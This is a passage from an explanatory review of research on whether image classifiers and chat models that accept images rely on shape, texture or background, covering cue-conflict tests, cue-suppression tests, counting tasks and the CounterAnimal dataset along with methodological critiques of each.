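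They then altered the training photographs at random in other ways, a practice called data augmentation. Turning photographs on their side made no difference to the score, but distorting the colours, blurring and adding noise all raised it. The table shows the results of combining these changes when training ResNet-50, with each row adding one change to the row above. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes.

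| Training | Names shape | Names texture | Shape-bias score | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
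| + alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Unlike the network trained on rotations, these networks got better at naming the shape. Their shape answers more than tripled, while the share of pictures for which they named either the shape or the texture stayed between 55% and 62%.

The last column gives less support for using the shape-bias score as a measure of shape recognition. Drawings have almost no texture, so a network that relies more on shape should do better on them. Accuracy on drawings rose by 8.1 points in total, of which colour distortion alone contributed 5.7. The last three changes together raised the shape-bias score by 26 points but accuracy on drawings by less than one point.

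Changes to the network itself mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism behind most language models, left the score about the same (20.2% against 23.2%). CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates, scored 20.3%. A network that learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same photograph, scored 37.0%, but a network trained with labels and the same alterations scored 40.4%. Hermann and colleagues could also identify an object's shape from the features of texture-biased networks, so these networks encode shape but give it little weight when classifying images.

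### Chat models that accept images

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the same conflict pictures to vision-language models, which are chat models that accept images. Such a model usually feeds the output of a vision encoder, often taken from CLIP, into a large language model along with the user's text. The team asked "Which option best describes the image?", listed the 16 categories and told the model to reply with a letter. Most models scored between 52.9% and 73.8%, well above ImageNet networks and well below people. GPT-4V scored 47.9% and refused to answer about a tenth of the time.

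Most of the difference from ImageNet networks seems to come from the encoder. The CLIP encoder that many of these models use scores about 60% when it classifies the pictures without a language model. Of 11 chat models, four had scores that differed statistically significantly from those of their own encoders, two higher and two lower, by up to 9.5 points. The language model still affects individual answers, since chat models and their encoders often made mistakes on different pictures.

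A user can also ask a chat model to attend to one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues tried simple requests such as "Identify the primary texture in the image", and also had a language model write prompts and revise them according to their scores. These prompts moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, from its usual 68% down to about 49% or up to about 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues. They searched for prompts using the test pictures, so the range on new pictures may be narrower. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape, their shape bias also fell only partway, from 96% to about 70%.

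Prompts work far better for some other cues. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven new kinds of conflict and tested 15 models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. Some images set two photographs side by side, laid one partly over another, or had the name of one object written across a picture of a different one. Others merged the coarse forms of one photograph with the fine detail of another, or put three photographs into the red, green and blue channels of a single image. For four of the models, the researchers searched for the best prompt for each cue, this time using different categories for the search and the final test.

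| Cue chosen | People | Four models, neutral prompt | Same models, prompted for this cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left photograph, not right | 51% | 47–72% | 100% |
| Written word, not object | 33% | 7–43% | 99–100% |
| Photograph behind, not in front | 41% | 45–48% | 54–68% |
| Coarse forms, not fine detail | 80% | 42–60% | 57–68% |
| Green channel, not red or blue | 71% | 47–61% | 49–64% |

The models showed no common pattern of bias under a neutral prompt, even within one family. The smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object over the written word 29.4% of the time, and the largest 96.5% of the time.

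Showing the models five solved examples rarely worked. When the examples all followed the written word, the models stated the rule in 74% to 100% of explanations if asked, but they chose the word in only 3% to 35% of cases.

Where prompts failed, Gavrikov and colleagues changed which cue two of the models chose by adding 32 trained vectors to the image data inside the encoder, leaving the model's weights as they were. On categories absent from the training, they could make the models choose the background photograph about 97% of the time or the coarse forms about 99% of the time. The models could therefore use both cues, although no prompt the team found made them do so reliably. This method also mostly failed on the colour channels.

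### Familiar objects with a part added or removed

A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so the test measures a model's preference rather than its accuracy. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) instead used pictures with a correct count that conflicts with what a model has learned about the world, such as a dog with five legs. They added a leg to 91 animals and a stripe to an Adidas-like logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Five chat models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then had to count the legs or stripes.

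All five models answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures. On altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven tasks and 2.12% on the animal task. In 75.7% of cases they gave the familiar answer, such as four legs for a dog.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures is weak evidence that the models can count, because a model that only recalls that dogs have four legs would also get it. The kind of mistake they made on altered pictures is better evidence that they rely on recall, since models that were merely bad at counting should have answered "three" or "six" as well as "four". But some of the pictures may also have been hard to make out, since people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%.

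When Vo and colleagues removed the background, familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, but accuracy rose only to 38.1% because the models often gave other wrong answers instead. The surroundings, such as the shoe on which a logo appears, evidently encourage the familiar answer. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of the test in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of one feature, such as a rabbit's ears. They kept most of the numbers small and checked every pair by hand. People choosing from four options were right on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, so the altered pictures are not hard to make out. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5%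 on the altered ones. The familiar number made up 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures, compared with the 33% or so expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The results were similar when the models answered without options.

A high score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict a high score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, got 64.6% of them right. Models also missed removals far more often than additions. They gave the familiar number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

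The pictures and the form of the questions differ between Vo and colleagues' test and this one, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% does not measure progress. On the counting questions in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of the original pictures but only 15.1% of the altered ones, and it gave the familiar answer for 84.5% of the altered ones. The size of the effect also depends on the subject. On the same benchmark's industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

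Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to get the models to count what a picture showed. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture, rather than the wording, seems to trigger the familiar number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images were digitally altered. The main tests ran without step-by-step reasoning, and switching it on in four of the open models added 3.8 points on average. The team did not report this comparison for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, which may gain more.

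## Images with one cue removed or shown alone

A conflict picture, in which shape and texture indicate different classes, shows which cue a network follows. In ordinary photographs the two cues agree, because a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, and a network's accuracy could depend on either. Calling ImageNet networks biased towards texture can mean that they follow texture in a conflict, that their accuracy on ordinary photographs depends more on texture than on shape, or that their architecture favours texture whatever the training data. These claims need separate experiments because one can be true while the others are false.

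Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. On 100 photographs, the object's shape always gives 2 units of evidence for the right class. Its texture gives 3 units on 60 of the photographs and none on the other 40, which show plain surfaces such as painted metal. In conflict pictures made with the strong textures, the network always chooses the texture's class, by 3 units to 2. But if the texture is removed from all 100 photographs, accuracy stays at 100% because the shape is still there. Removing the shape instead could make the network misclassify up to 40 of them. The network therefore prefers texture when the cues conflict, but relies on shape for its accuracy.

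The example is plausible because Geirhos and colleagues built their conflict pictures only from texture photographs that all four of their networks could recognize.

### Objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to both the pictures and the way people responded to them. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture, so in a picture that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair, a network that answers "chair" may have recognized pieces of chairs. This is a particular problem for manufactured things, whose "textures" came from photographs of many copies of the same object.

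Style transfer also repaints the whole picture, including the background. Convolutional networks collect evidence from every position in an image, so they receive texture evidence from everywhere but shape evidence only from the object. The original experiment provides some support for this objection, since networks preferred texture less strongly when it appeared only inside the object's outline. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had also confined the texture to the object, by filling silhouettes with the surface of something else.

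The last objection is that the human score of 95.9% may partly reflect how people answered. They clicked on silhouette icons for each category, which may have nudged them towards matching shapes. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead in their own study, but they did not show people conflict pictures, so nobody knows how much the icons mattered.

### Measuring the accuracy that remains

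Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy is left, instead of setting cues against each other. They use two transformations for each cue. The last two columns of the table give their estimates of how much texture and shape survive, where 1 means no loss. The texture estimate is based on local contrast and fine detail, and the shape estimate is based on how well the edges still line up with those of the original.

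| Cue weakened | Transformation | What it does | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffle | Cuts the image into square tiles and rearranges them at random | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Shape | Patch rotation | Turns each tile but leaves it in place | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Texture | Gaussian blur | Smooths everything | 0.35 | 0.66 |
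| Colour | Grayscale | Removes colour | – | – |
| Colour | Channel shuffle | Swaps the red, green and blue channels | – | – |

Both shape figures are for a 6 × 6 grid. In the main experiment, the team used patch shuffle on a 3 × 3 grid to break up an object's overall outline (global shape) and on a 6 × 6 grid to break up its parts as well (local shape). They used the bilateral filter for texture and grayscale for colour.

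The test set had 800 photographs, 50 in each of the 16 categories of the conflict experiment. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second, then clicked on a category name or on "not clear". For the networks, the team added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category got more than half. The results below give accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

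| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

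ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. A network that only adds up evidence from tiny patches, as a BagNet does, should have kept more of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled to remove local shape. On a 6 × 6 grid each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so about 60% of all 9 × 9-pixel patches would lie inside a single tile and stay intact. ResNet-50 evidently needs larger pieces of the object than these patches.

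Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and suggest that the conflict experiment may have detected the same reliance. The two results are compatible if networks rely on fragments of intermediate size. For example, a piece of a chair counts as texture when style transfer scatters copies of it across an image of a boat, but as local shape when shuffling the image cuts the piece in two.

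### Doubts about the size of the effect

Most of the test photographs were ones that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. The team added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens, which had too few such photographs. A network can lose some of the evidence in a photograph it classifies with high confidence and still classify it correctly, so this selection probably makes ResNet-50 look less dependent on each cue than it is.

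The team also tested ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, without selecting photographs it classified confidently. On average, it kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as in the main experiment. This may be partly because the task was harder, since texture probably helps more in telling two breeds of dog apart than in telling a dog from a truck. Removing local shape still reduced accuracy more than removing texture in 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which look much the same after shuffling.

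Requiring the right category to get more than half the probability also affects the results a little. When the team took the most probable category, ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape instead of 28%, and 84% without texture instead of 80%.

A more serious problem is that shuffling also adds artificial edges wherever the image is cut. The texture estimate in the first table can't reflect this because its formula caps the result at 1. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying them from a shuffled photograph onto the otherwise unchanged original. On an 8 × 8 grid, ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy with the added edges and 7% after a real shuffle. They conclude that artificial edges alone do not explain the loss. But if the effects of adding edges and rearranging the pieces simply add up, the edges account for about half of it.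 For ResNet-50 with modern training, which kept 55% with the edges and 34% after the shuffle, they account for about two-thirds. These shares are rough, partly because the added edges also interrupt some of the object's real contours.

When shuffling removed local shape, modern training raised the accuracy the network kept from 28% to 62%, so architecture alone does not determine how much shuffling lowers accuracy. But the network may still rely on local shape just as much. Its training included photographs with rectangles erased or pasted in from other photographs, so it may have become used to abrupt edges like those that shuffling creates. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images could affect their results.

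The cue that matters most also depends on the subject of the images. The team trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks differed most from networks trained on everyday photographs when colour was removed. The aerial and satellite networks depended most on texture, as expected with classes such as farmland and residential areas. Starting from ImageNet weights before fine-tuning on the aerial and satellite images reduced the damage from losing texture or colour by up to 20%, but increased the damage from losing shape by up to 7%. Because the comparison is with networks trained from scratch, these differences probably come from pretraining.

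### Removing equal amounts of shape and texture

To compare the accuracy lost from removing texture and from removing shape, a researcher has to remove similar amounts of each. By the team's estimates, the bilateral filter leaves about half the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

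Nor do the estimates share a scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape estimate, because the edges no longer line up, although nobody would have trouble recognizing the object. They propose measuring how much each transformation blurs the distinctions between categories. They describe every image by a long list of wavelet measurements, which record the strength of coarse and fine detail in each region and involve no neural network. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. Within this space, separability is

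*J* = (spread between category averages) / (spread of images within categories)

and the damage done by a transformation, which they call the Semantic Degradation Index, is

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original)

If *J* falls from 4 to 3, for example, the index is 0.25. The team weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image. They applied each at many strengths and compared how much accuracy networks kept at similar index values. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which reverses the ranking that Burgert and colleagues found.

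Matching the damage may not have caused the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both transformations. In a preliminary test with one setting of each transformation and no matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. By the edge-based estimates, this distortion left less shape than the 6 × 6 shuffle (about 0.12 against 0.18), but the shuffle had cut ResNet-50 to 28%. Stretching an outline apparently does far less harm than cutting it up, even when both move the edges equally far from their original places. Blur softens outlines as well as surfaces, so some of the damage attributed to texture may be damage to shape.

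The index may overstate the harm done by a distortion that mostly moves things around, because its wavelet measurements depend on where things are in the image. The comparison would then pair strong blur with distortion that is milder than it appears, and networks would seem to rely more on texture than they do. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the space, which had up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 photographs on which they measured the original separability. With so few photographs per dimension, some of that separability is probably accidental, and any alteration would destroy the accidental part. They limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and measurements they used. Applying the index to shuffled and bilaterally filtered photographs would show how much of the disagreement comes from unequal damage.

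### Showing each cue alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise other problems with the conflict pictures. One is that the two cues are not equally easy to see. In some pictures the texture overwhelms the shape, as when elephant skin covers a keyboard. People asked to name both cues got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures.

They also object to scoring by a ratio. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%:

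8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

The second network recognizes both cues far better, but the score cannot reveal it.

Restricting the labels causes a further distortion. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for a picture, but the scoring allows only "cat" and "dog", the network gets credit for recognizing a cat. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of conflict pictures and the texture in 21% when every label was allowed. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. For ResNet-50, the restriction had little effect on the ratio, lowering the texture preference from about 0.81 to 0.78. People in the original experiment could choose only among the 16 categories, which is a reason to restrict the labels for networks too.

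The replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. The team chose 20 classes based on ImageNet's. People recognize ten of them mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The team collected 300 photographs per class, mostly from the web, to make 6,000 images. For the shape classes, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew its remaining contours as white lines on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranged them to fill the image, so no outline remained. They then removed unclear images by hand. People named 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images correctly.

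A network's sensitivity to a cue depends on how high it ranks the right class among all its labels. If the right class for image *i* has rank *rᵢ*, then over *N* images:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*_N)

Ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 100 on four images would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01)/4 = 0.44. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure gives a wrong answer more credit when the correct class ranks higher. The team compute shape sensitivity on the shape images and texture sensitivity on the texture images. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

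By this measure, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. The sensitivities in the paper's appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50 instead. The lower figure is compatible with the earlier one because the new images contain no competing cues. A network could recognize line drawings of clocks and patches of strawberry equally well, and still classify by texture when shape and texture conflict.

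The value near one half also depends on the images. Harder drawings would have lowered the shape sensitivity and easier patches would have raised the texture sensitivity, and either would have made the same network look more biased towards texture. The choice of classes also affects the result. Kim and colleagues judge their test partly by whether it detects a stronger shape preference in networks trained with methods meant to encourage one. It did for the 20 chosen classes, but none of the increases was statistically significant for classes with less distinctive shapes or textures.

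The separate sensitivities are more informative than the new ratio. In the team's tests, adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, raised the shape-bias score on conflict pictures from 0.22 for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.74 for one of the most strongly trained versions. But the adversarially trained network was worse than the ordinary one at recognizing either cue alone, with sensitivities of 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture. Its high score probably reflects a loss of texture recognition on the conflict pictures more than any gain in shape recognition.

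Kim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with what appears to be the same modern recipe that Burgert and colleagues used. Its shape sensitivity was 0.83 and its texture sensitivity 0.67, both well above the ordinary network's, but its shape-bias score on the conflict pictures was 0.21, almost the same as before. Either kind of test alone would therefore have been misleading, because the recipe made the network much better at recognizing shapes alone and better at handling shuffled photographs without changing which cue it usually follows when the two conflict.

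### Whether the architecture favours texture

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a talk on a conference position paper, defends a stronger form of the original claim, arguing that texture bias comes from convolution itself. Convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods, and pooling, which merges neighbouring results, discards the exact positions that define an object's overall shape. Kayyam therefore argues that more data or altered training photographs may change a network's answers but will not remove the bias. Kayyam also criticizes the conflict pictures for putting texture in the background and the suppression test for leaving some of each cue behind. In the paper itself, *Position*, Kayyam adds that much of the evidence for shape bias shows only sensitivity to local fragments, not to the arrangement of a whole object. The results of Burgert and colleagues are consistent with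 this, since ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy when the global shape was broken up.

Kayyam's experiment uses images 28 pixels square. In training, every square contains a striped grating and every circle contains dots, so a network can solve the task with either cue. The figures vary in size and position, which prevents a network from using location as a shortcut. Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch on 5,000 of these images, with ten runs of each, and tested them in four conditions:

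- the same pairings as in training;
- swapped pairings, such as a square filled with dots;
- texture alone, covering the whole image;
- shape alone, without either texture.

The networks were nearly perfect on the familiar pairings, but their accuracy fell sharply on the swapped ones, where they classified images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests both showed a preference for texture. A convolutional network with sparse activations, in which only a few units respond at a time, made more use of shape, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

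Both cues predict the label perfectly in this experiment's training data, so a difference in predictiveness cannot explain why a network favours one of them. Tests of finished ImageNet models can't rule out that explanation, because nobody controls how well each cue predicts the class in ImageNet.

Equally predictive cues can differ in how easy they are to learn. On a grid of 28 pixels, a small circle differs from a small square mainly at the corners, while stripes differ from dots all over the figure. The texture-alone images also contain more texture than any training image, which gives texture the same kind of advantage that Kayyam objects to in the conflict pictures. On Hermann and colleagues' letter figures, where the cues were more evenly matched, standard convolutional networks learned shape at least as easily as texture.

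Two of the comparison networks, a multilayer perceptron and a vision transformer, also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Neither uses convolution, and the transformer can combine information from across the whole image. The tendency must therefore come at least partly from something other than convolution, perhaps the images or the way these networks learn.

The experiment also cannot measure the bias of an ImageNet model, because none of its networks were trained on ImageNet. It supports the narrower claim that several small networks rely on texture when an easy texture and a harder shape predict the label equally well. ImageNet training might strengthen or weaken that tendency. Training can also override it, as training on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs did for ResNet-50. Kayyam responds that networks trained this way will fall back on texture when the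 data change again. That prediction is testable, but the experiment with small figures does not test it.

Better evidence that architecture matters comes from the ImageNet networks that Kim and colleagues compared. A network's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence a single unit in its last convolutional layer. Across 14 convolutional networks trained with only basic cropping, those with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture, with rank correlations of 0.94 and −0.91. Five of them show the trend:

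| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Receptive field size is a straightforward explanation for the BagNets, because a network limited to patches 9 pixels wide cannot follow an outline. It explains the ResNets less well. A unit in ResNet-50 can already receive information from the whole input image, which is usually 224 pixels wide, so a larger receptive field adds nothing in principle. ResNet-152 also has three times as many layers, which could explain its higher shape sensitivity just as well.

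A full-scale version of Kayyam's experiment would be more informative about ImageNet architectures. Researchers could repaint ImageNet's training photographs in a different style for each class, so that shape and style both identify the class, and train several architectures on them from scratch. They would first need to check that each architecture learns the classes about as fast from shape alone as from style alone. If the convolutional networks then classified pictures combining one class's shape with another's style by their style, and the other networks did not, convolution would be the likely cause.

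## Photographs sorted by background

A researcher can change a picture's background without changing the object, which is much harder to do with shape or texture. Some teams paste objects onto new scenery. This gives them full control, but the pictures look unnatural. Others collect ordinary photographs and sort them by background. These look natural, but a polar bear on grass may also differ from one on snow in its pose, its size in the frame or how much of it is hidden.

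### Objects pasted onto new scenery

ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, groups ImageNet classes into nine broad categories such as dog and bird. In one version, each object appears on a background taken from an unrelated class. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CLIP model scored 91.9% on these pictures and 95.2% with the background replaced by plain grey, so the wrong backgrounds lowered its score by only about three points.

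Pasting an object onto a new background leaves hard outlines, mismatched lighting and bits of the old background. These traces can be mistaken for background bias if the control photographs are unedited. They could also hide a bias, because a hard outline makes the object stand out.

Waterbirds, another well-known dataset, consists entirely of composites, each showing a water bird or a land bird pasted onto a water or land background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's accuracy on the same birds against both backgrounds. For water birds, accuracy was 88.3% over water and 70.1% over land. For land birds, it was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. Pasting alone can't explain these drops of 18.2 and 8.6 points, although a bird cut from a water scene may still blend in better with water.

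### How CounterAnimal chose its photographs

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) suspected that CLIP looked robust only because most test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They built CounterAnimal from real photographs to target CLIP's weaknesses.

They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and removed unclear ones by hand. They labelled each background as one of 14 kinds, such as snow, grass or sky. They then used a CLIP model to classify the photographs, choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The model was a ViT-B/32, a fairly small network that processes an image in 32-pixel squares, trained on LAION-400M. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The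 background with the highest accuracy became the animal's easy group, and the one with the lowest became its hard group. The set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but only 41.8% in trees.

Wang and colleagues sorted the photographs by accuracy, not by how common the background was, although other researchers often call the two groups "common" and "uncommon". They checked frequency afterwards by searching LAION-5B, a larger web collection, for the 100 images closest to each animal's name. By their counts, the easy background was more common for 36 of 44 animals, so the model tends to do better on backgrounds that usually appear with the animal online.

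The CLIP model used for selection scored 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones, a drop of 30.2 points. The other CLIP models dropped by between 6.6 and 24.2 points, and ImageNet models by between 7.7 and 20.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have learned background associations that have little influence on ImageNet models. Larger CLIP models and those trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller drops, but more data alone did not reliably reduce the drop.

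The team also proved that, in a simplified linear version of CLIP training, a model learns to rely on a background that nearly always accompanies a caption. The proof shows that CLIP training does not prevent background bias, but it leaves open whether CLIP training produces more of it than ordinary training does.

The gap between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models is also smaller among more accurate models. Among models with about 73% accuracy on the easy photographs, one CLIP model dropped by 24.2 points and an ImageNet-trained VGG-11 by 17.3. A CLIP model with 80.9% accuracy dropped by 17.6 points, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with 81.4% dropped by 15.4. Near 89%, the most closely matched CLIP and ImageNet-trained models dropped by 9.4 and 7.7 points, respectively.

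### Why choosing images by one model's failures exaggerates its weakness

Suppose that models A and B have the same bias, and both truly lose 10 points of accuracy on every animal when the background changes. The measured drops are noisy, because each group has a limited number of photographs and each model has its own quirks. Suppose the error is +10 points for half of the animals and −10 for the other half, independently for each model. A's measured drop is then 20 points for half of the animals and 0 for the rest. B's measured drops are also split between 20 and 0, but a different half of the animals gets the 20-point drop.

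Researchers now keep only the animals for which A's drop is more than 5 points.

| | A's average drop | B's average drop |
|---|---|---|
| All animals | 10 | 10 |
| Animals kept because A did badly | 20 | 10 |

A looks twice as biased as B. Testing with new photographs of the same animals would remove the part of the error that came from the choice of photographs. Running A again on the same photographs would give the same answers, so it would not correct the error.

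The models may also share some of the error. Suppose 5 points of it affect both models, because the photographs on one background happen to be harder, and another 5 points are separate for each model. If the researchers keep only the animals for which A drops by 20 points, B drops by an average of 15 points on them. The set then overstates the bias of both models, A's more than B's.

CounterAnimal has about 145 photographs per group, so the sampling error on one group's accuracy is about 4 points, far too small to explain most of a 30-point average drop. Effects specific to one model can be larger than this sampling error. For example, the model used for selection recognized 84.5% of beavers in water and 67.0% of those on grass, while ViT-B/16, a similar CLIP model trained on the same data, recognized 75.7% in water and 85.0% on grass.

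Wang and colleagues also repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of the CLIP model. The table gives the drops on both sets in percentage points, with averages calculated from their figures for individual models.

| Model | Set chosen by CLIP ViT-B/32 | Set chosen by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| 27 other CLIP models, average | 16.6 | 15.6 |
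| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| 14 other ImageNet models, average | 13.9 | 21.5 |

ImageNet models dropped less than CLIP models on the first set and more on the second. The team take this as evidence that the two families learn different background associations and that their procedure can find either kind. The ImageNet results support this, since 14 networks not used in the selection also dropped by about 8 points more on ResNet-50's set. The CLIP results give much less support, because the 27 CLIP models not used in the selection dropped by about 16 points on both sets. Much of the selecting model's extra weakness on CounterAnimal is therefore probably specific to that model. Researchers could compare the two families fairly if they chose the backgrounds by how often they occur with each animal, without using either kind of model.

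The drops also depend on the wording of the captions. Averaging over 80 wordings, instead of using only "A photo of" and the animal's name, reduced the selecting model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points. The team suggests that the selection had mainly overfitted the original wording. But the same change reduced the drops of three other ViT-B/32 models by 3 to 5 points, so overfitting can explain only part of the reduction.

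ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that a model misclassified, but that model was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, so the selection favours models that make different mistakes, including CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) uses a less one-sided collection, which combines misleading images found by examining CLIP with 50 known artifacts of ImageNet. On this collection, CLIP was more robust to misleading associations than linear classifiers were, the opposite of what CounterAnimal's ranking might suggest.

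### Removing the background from CounterAnimal

If the background causes the drop between the easy and hard photographs, removing it from both groups should close the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each photograph. They replaced everything outside the chosen outline with grey, cropped the picture to a square around the animal and enlarged it to the original size.

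The gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 for one CLIP model, ViT-L/14. It barely changed for two others, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a larger ViT-H/14. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than misleading backgrounds.

They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline of the region to focus on. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence against a background effect because the background was still in the picture.

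The team used the correct label to pick the outline, choosing the one that gave the right class the highest probability. This could select a patch of water that happens to suggest "pelican", but picking outlines without the label hardly changed the gap, which was 8.8 points instead of 8.5.

Cropping is a more serious complication because it makes small animals larger. If the animals in the hard photographs tend to be smaller, cropping alone would narrow the gap, and an effect of size would be wrongly attributed to the background. Wang and colleagues discarded photographs in which the animal did not fill most of the frame, but they did not match the two groups for size. Cropping to the same square without greying out the background would show how much of the 6.5-point reduction comes from enlargement.

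The remaining 8.5 points could also include some indirect effects of background. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, and an animal in a tree may be partly hidden by branches. Greying out the background does not change the pose or reveal the hidden parts.

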